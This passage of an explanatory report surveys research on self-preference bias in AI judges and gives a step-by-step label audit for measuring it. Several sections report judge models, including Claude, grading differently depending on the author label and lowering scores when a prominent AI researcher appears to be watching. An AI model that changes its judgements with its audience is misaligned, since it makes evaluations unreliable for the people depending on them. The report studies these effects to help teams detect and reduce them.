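The researchers also trained the Llama 8B and Qwen 7B base models on the same collection of conversations, UltraChat-200k, after which their DBG scores were 2.1 and 1.1. The comparison scores are uncertain because the paper gives two pairs for what it calls the same two models, 10.5 and 2.1 in one place and 6.1 and 7.6 in another. The first pair may belong to the base models. With either pair, both models favoured themselves less after the shared training.

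This result shows that post-training data can change a judge's self-preference, but it doesn't involve modesty. The researchers expected shared data to make the two models' answers and judgements more alike, which would leave each judge with less of its own style to prefer. The models were also trained to imitate conversations, without human ratings, so the result can't show what human feedback does.

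No published study appears to have compared a model before and after RLHF while changing the author label. A base model would be a poor starting point because it has no settled identity, so "your own work" would have no clear meaning for it. A better test would compare two later versions of one model, the first trained only to imitate example conversations and the second also trained on human feedback. Both would receive the same statement of their identity and grade the same work, labelled once with their own developer's name and once with a rival's. If human feedback causes overcorrection, the second version should give lower scores under its own developer's name than under the rival's, and this gap should be smaller, absent or reversed in the first version. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes its OLMo models at several stages of post-training, so outside researchers could run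 this test.

### Grading in front of an AI researcher

If training teaches a judge to avoid looking partial, the judge might be stricter when someone who cares about partiality is reading. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan et al., 2026) tested how a user's identity affects a model by adding a name, an email address and a short description of the user's work to the context that Claude Code gives the model. The 280 users were split into four groups of 70: prominent people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the public.

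In the grading task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100 exchanges from 1 to 10. The exchanges came from a public training dataset, but the prompt called each one "output from Claude". Claude's grades were on average 0.11 points lower for the prominent AI figures than for the general public. Grades for the invented people at the same organisations were also lower than for the general public, but by less.

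Claude saw the same author label with every user, so this difference measures sensitivity to the audience, not to authorship. Most of the difference was a general drop in scores, although Claude also ranked 28 of the 100 exchanges differently. Judge severity *V*(*j*) isn't quite constant, then, since it can change with the user. A judge could therefore look harsh on its own family because its developer's staff ran that part of the test.

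The effect also appears in models other than Claude. The test covered 24 models from six families, with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, as the user. Twenty-one models gave her lower grades than they gave ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant for 13. Models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek have no reason to compensate for a bias towards Anthropic, but they may have learned to expect that an alignment researcher wants a more critical answer.

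Overcorrection makes a narrower prediction, which is that an expert audience should lower a judge's scores more for its own side's work than for a rival's:

(own label, AI researcher − own label, ordinary user) − (rival label, AI researcher − rival label, ordinary user) < 0.

When Zhong and colleagues attributed the exchanges to "GPT" instead of "Claude", the gap between audiences narrowed but didn't close. Overcorrection would change the gap in this direction, but the gap also narrowed when they wrote "an AI model", and when they combined that wording with an instruction to be objective. The published text doesn't give the sizes of these changes, so it's hard to say whether Claude's name mattered or whether any change to the prompt would have had a similar effect.

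In a second run, with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, grades fell by about 0.05 points for prominent AI figures when the prompt quoted an exchange, and by 0.07 to 0.08 when the exchange appeared as GLM's own earlier reply. The extra drop of 0.02 or 0.03 points is another hint of compensatory rigour, but the researchers don't report testing whether it is more than noise.

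## How should model judges be used when the direction of bias is uncertain?

Published results don't justify a fixed correction, such as adding half a point to the scores a judge gives its own family's work, because the direction of the bias changes with the judge, the task, the criterion and the label. It is safer for a team to use remedies that don't depend on the direction, such as hiding the author or using judges from uninvolved companies, and to test the judge on the team's own material.

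### Why a fixed correction is unsafe

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* compared 20 judges that had all answered the same 100 requests. Two other models scored the answers on a ten-point scale, and the researchers paired each judge's answers with other models' answers that scored within 0.25 points. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times, then subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs of other models' answers.

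Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. The results ranged from +0.307 for Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average was +0.017, so a correction based on it would barely change any judge's result. A correction based on LongCat's result would make Claude's bias worse.

The researchers suggest that Claude may be overcorrecting, which would make this one of the larger pieces of evidence for compensatory rigour. But Claude may instead pass over its own answers because it prefers a style it seldom writes in, and their baseline can't rule this out. The baseline counts each pair of outside answers in both directions, so it always equals half the share of pairs on which the judge was consistent, whatever style the judge prefers. Other judges' verdicts on the same pairs would help show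 whether Claude was unusually harsh.

The direction of the bias can also depend on the task, as it did for Llama 4 Maverick on code and medical advice, or on the criterion, as it did for novelty and feasibility in the research proposals that Chae and colleagues tested. The language of the instructions also affected Qwen's penalty for its own family's name.

### Removing labels

Removing author labels prevents them from making the judge either harsher or more lenient. Labels can appear in filenames, code comments and signatures as well as in the prompt, so all of these need to be checked.

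Blind grading doesn't stop a judge from recognising or simply liking its own family's style. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which large models favoured their own answers when the authors were anonymous, and did so less when they saw real names. Smaller models did the reverse. Blind grading may therefore leave some judges more biased than labelled grading would, although it removes one cause of bias.

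### Disguising the author

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to hide the style as well. Their judges compared answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each answer consisted of a chosen option and a short reason. The researchers looked at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, and kept only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers.

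Another model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The table gives the results for the four judges with published figures. The middle columns are calculated from the judges' accuracy when their own answers were wrong.

| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer, original | After two synonyms | Recognition of own answers, original | After two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
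| Kimi K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.7% | 68.6% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Undeserved votes fell by 3 to 7 percentage points, so most of them remained. Recognition explains the drop better for some judges than for others. Mistral rarely recognised its own answers even before the text was changed, yet its votes changed the most. Damage to the text is unlikely to explain the drop, because human raters saw no difference in quality and the same changes had much less effect on judges that hadn't written the answers.

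A similar method worked on some code. The researchers had a model rewrite programs in a different style and checked that they still produced the same output. With the rewritten programs, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 39% to 50% when it compared its own faulty code with GPT-4o's correct code. Llama 3.1 70B stayed at 37% in the same comparison.

Self-preference returned when each judge paraphrased its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The judges became better at identifying their own answers and voted for their own wrong answers more often. With no difference in style left, they seem to have chosen the answer they agreed with. Rewording an answer cannot remove that preference without changing what the answer claims.

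Some of these votes may not have been self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the reading task with other models' wrong answers as a baseline, Llama 4 Scout's bias fell from 35.3 points to 6.5. The bias of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B fell below zero, to −7.6 and −6.5, so they supported their own wrong answers less than those of other models.

Disguising a judge's own answers can also make it less accurate. DeepSeek-V3 voted for its own wrong answers less often after the synonym swap, but its overall accuracy fell by 2.8%, so it must also have rejected more of its own correct answers. That change would worsen the bias of a judge that is already too hard on itself. Mahbub and Feng found that their weaker judges underestimated their own win rates, but didn't test whether disguising the answers could correct this.

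### Splitting a judgement into smaller questions

When a judge gives a single overall verdict, one attractive feature, such as a familiar layout, can influence how it rates everything else. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* instead had the judge make five choices between the two answers, one each for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer chosen at least three times won.

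This method reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% across four judges. Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%; the average reduction for the other three was less than 20%. All four initially favoured themselves, so the result doesn't show whether the method would help a judge that marks itself down. The paper also describes the original method both as a single choice and as separate scores for each answer, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from splitting the question.

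Asking the judge to reason step by step is a less reliable remedy. In the same study it sometimes slightly increased self-preference, and Roytburg and colleagues found that it often did so for Qwen models. It can still make verdicts more accurate, which is a good reason to use it, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge is impartial.

### Panels from several families

A panel dilutes any one judge's bias, whether favourable or harsh, as long as no family dominates it. Awuni and colleagues compared different panels with one that gave four families equal weight. When one judge shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes changed. Using Gemma as the only judge changed 58.3%, mostly because Gemma tended to choose whichever answer came first.

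Excluding the author's family from judging its work is a stronger safeguard, but it can skew the comparison if the judges differ in severity. In the earlier example with three unbiased judges, A shifted scores by −0.6, B by 0 and C by +0.3. If each judge skips its own work, B and C raise A's work by an average of 0.15, while A and B lower C's work by an average of 0.3. A gains 0.45 points on C only because of the exclusion rule. Using the same judges for every work, all from families that produced none of it, avoids this.

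Adding judges also helps less than their number suggests, because models often make the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* equally noisy judges have an average correlation of ρ, their average score is as precise as that of

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, nine judges are worth 9/5, or fewer than two.

### When judges agree and are wrong

Zhang and colleagues went beyond averaging and trained a small neural network to correct each judge towards the panel's consensus. Ten models answered the same prompts and judged one another's answers in pairs. The direction of bias also varied between these judges. GPT-4o gave itself a 26% win rate, compared with an average of 42% across judges, while GLM-4-Flash gave itself 34%, compared with an average of 18%. Both gaps are 16 percentage points, though the paper reports them as relative differences of −38% and +90%.

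The method, UDA, changes how each verdict affects a model's Elo rating, a running score borrowed from chess:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − predicted chance of winning).

Normally *K* is fixed and the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. UDA's network compares the two answers with the judge's own answer to the same prompt, then chooses a value of *K* and a result between 0 and 1. This means a verdict can count for less when it seems to reflect the judge's preference for its own style. Training needs no human ratings because its target is the average of the judges' uncorrected ratings.

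With UDA, the spread between judges' ratings on 100 new prompts fell by 63.4%, and their average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But simply averaging the uncorrected judges' ratings gave a correlation of 0.89, so a team that can run the whole panel would have done better on this test by doing that. UDA looks more useful for a team that has to rely on one judge after training the network.

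The researchers also trained a version without any information about the judge's own answer. The judges then agreed with one another slightly more than under the full method, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, below its starting value. Greater agreement among judges therefore doesn't show that they are more accurate. A panel can agree because its members share a bias, and adjusting a well-calibrated judge to match that panel makes that judge worse.

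### Other biases can be larger

Formatting is a likely source of shared bias. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine ways of reducing bias across five judges, using pairs of answers that should have tied. It measured each bias as the share of verdicts favoring one kind of answer minus the share favoring the other.

| Preference tested | Range across the five judges |
|---|---|
| Answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, over plain prose | +0.10 to +0.76 |
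| Longer answers over shorter ones | −0.12 to +0.44 |
| The answer shown first | No more than 0.04 in size |

Two people who compared 30 of the formatting pairs preferred the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. A judge could therefore appear harsh on its own family because that family writes plainer answers. Giving all answers the same formatting before grading would remove this explanation.

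Some teams still have reason to worry about the order in which answers are presented. Soumik found a small effect of order, but the test used two identical answers and allowed ties. The older judges in Awuni and colleagues' study reversed more than half of their verdicts on answers that differed when the order was swapped.

No method was best in every test. Combining step-by-step reasoning, a rubric and a second judgement with the order reversed raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% on MT-Bench, but made no clear difference for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Judging each pair in both orders and calling every disagreement a tie lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, because it turned correct verdicts into ties. The main text doesn't include self-preference scores, so the comparison can't show which method reduces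 that bias most.

### A label audit

A team can measure its own judge's label effect with the work it normally grades. The steps are:

1. Choose a varied set of items and remove all signs of authorship. Use the same system prompt, tools and scoring instructions as in normal grading, and tell each judge which model it is.
2. Have the judge grade each item three times in separate conversations: with no label, with its own name as the author, and with a rival's name.
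3. Repeat all three conditions with a judge from a third company.
4. For each item, subtract the score under the rival's name from the score under the first judge's name. Do this for both judges, then subtract the second judge's result from the first's.

These invented averages show how to read the results:

| Judge | No label | First judge's name | Rival's name | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
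| First judge | 7.1 | 6.8 | 7.1 | −0.3 |
| Uninvolved judge | 7.0 | 6.9 | 7.0 | −0.1 |

The uninvolved judge also gives lower scores under the first judge's name, which suggests that reputation accounts for about 0.1 points. The remaining −0.2 is specific to the first judge. The blind scores show that the first judge's own name lowered its score and the rival's name didn't raise it.

The number of items depends on the smallest effect worth detecting, δ, and on the standard deviation of the paired differences, *s*. The formula is the one used earlier to plan the study of critiques, with the same 5% significance level and 80% chance of detection:

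*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / δ².

To detect a shift of 0.2 points when *s* is 1.0, the team needs 7.84 / 0.04 = 196 items. Detecting a shift of 0.1 points would take 784 items.

The value of *s* has to come from the differences that the team tests. If each judge's label effect has a standard deviation of 1.0 and the two judges' effects are uncorrelated, the difference between them has twice the variance of either effect. The team then needs 392 items. If the effects have a correlation of 0.5 across items, 196 is enough. A pilot with about 30 items can give a rough estimate of *s*. As in the study of critiques, new items help more than repeated grades of the same item.

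With 392 items, the audit needs 392 × 3 × 2 = 2,352 grades. At the prices Soumik reports, from about $0.001 to $0.015 per judgement, that would cost about $2 to $35.

A null result does not rule out a penalty. With 196 items and a standard deviation of 1.0, the 95% margin of error is ±0.14 points, so a measured effect of −0.05 is consistent with a true penalty of almost 0.2 points. A team that wants separate answers for five criteria should also use a stricter significance level. At 1% for each criterion, it would need about 292 items instead of 196.

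If the audit finds a shift, the team should hide the labels instead of adding points back, since the measured shift applies only to that judge, prompt and kind of work. If the judge has to see the author's name, as when it reviews code inside a shared project, a judge from an uninvolved company is the better choice. The team has to rerun the audit whenever the judge model changes.
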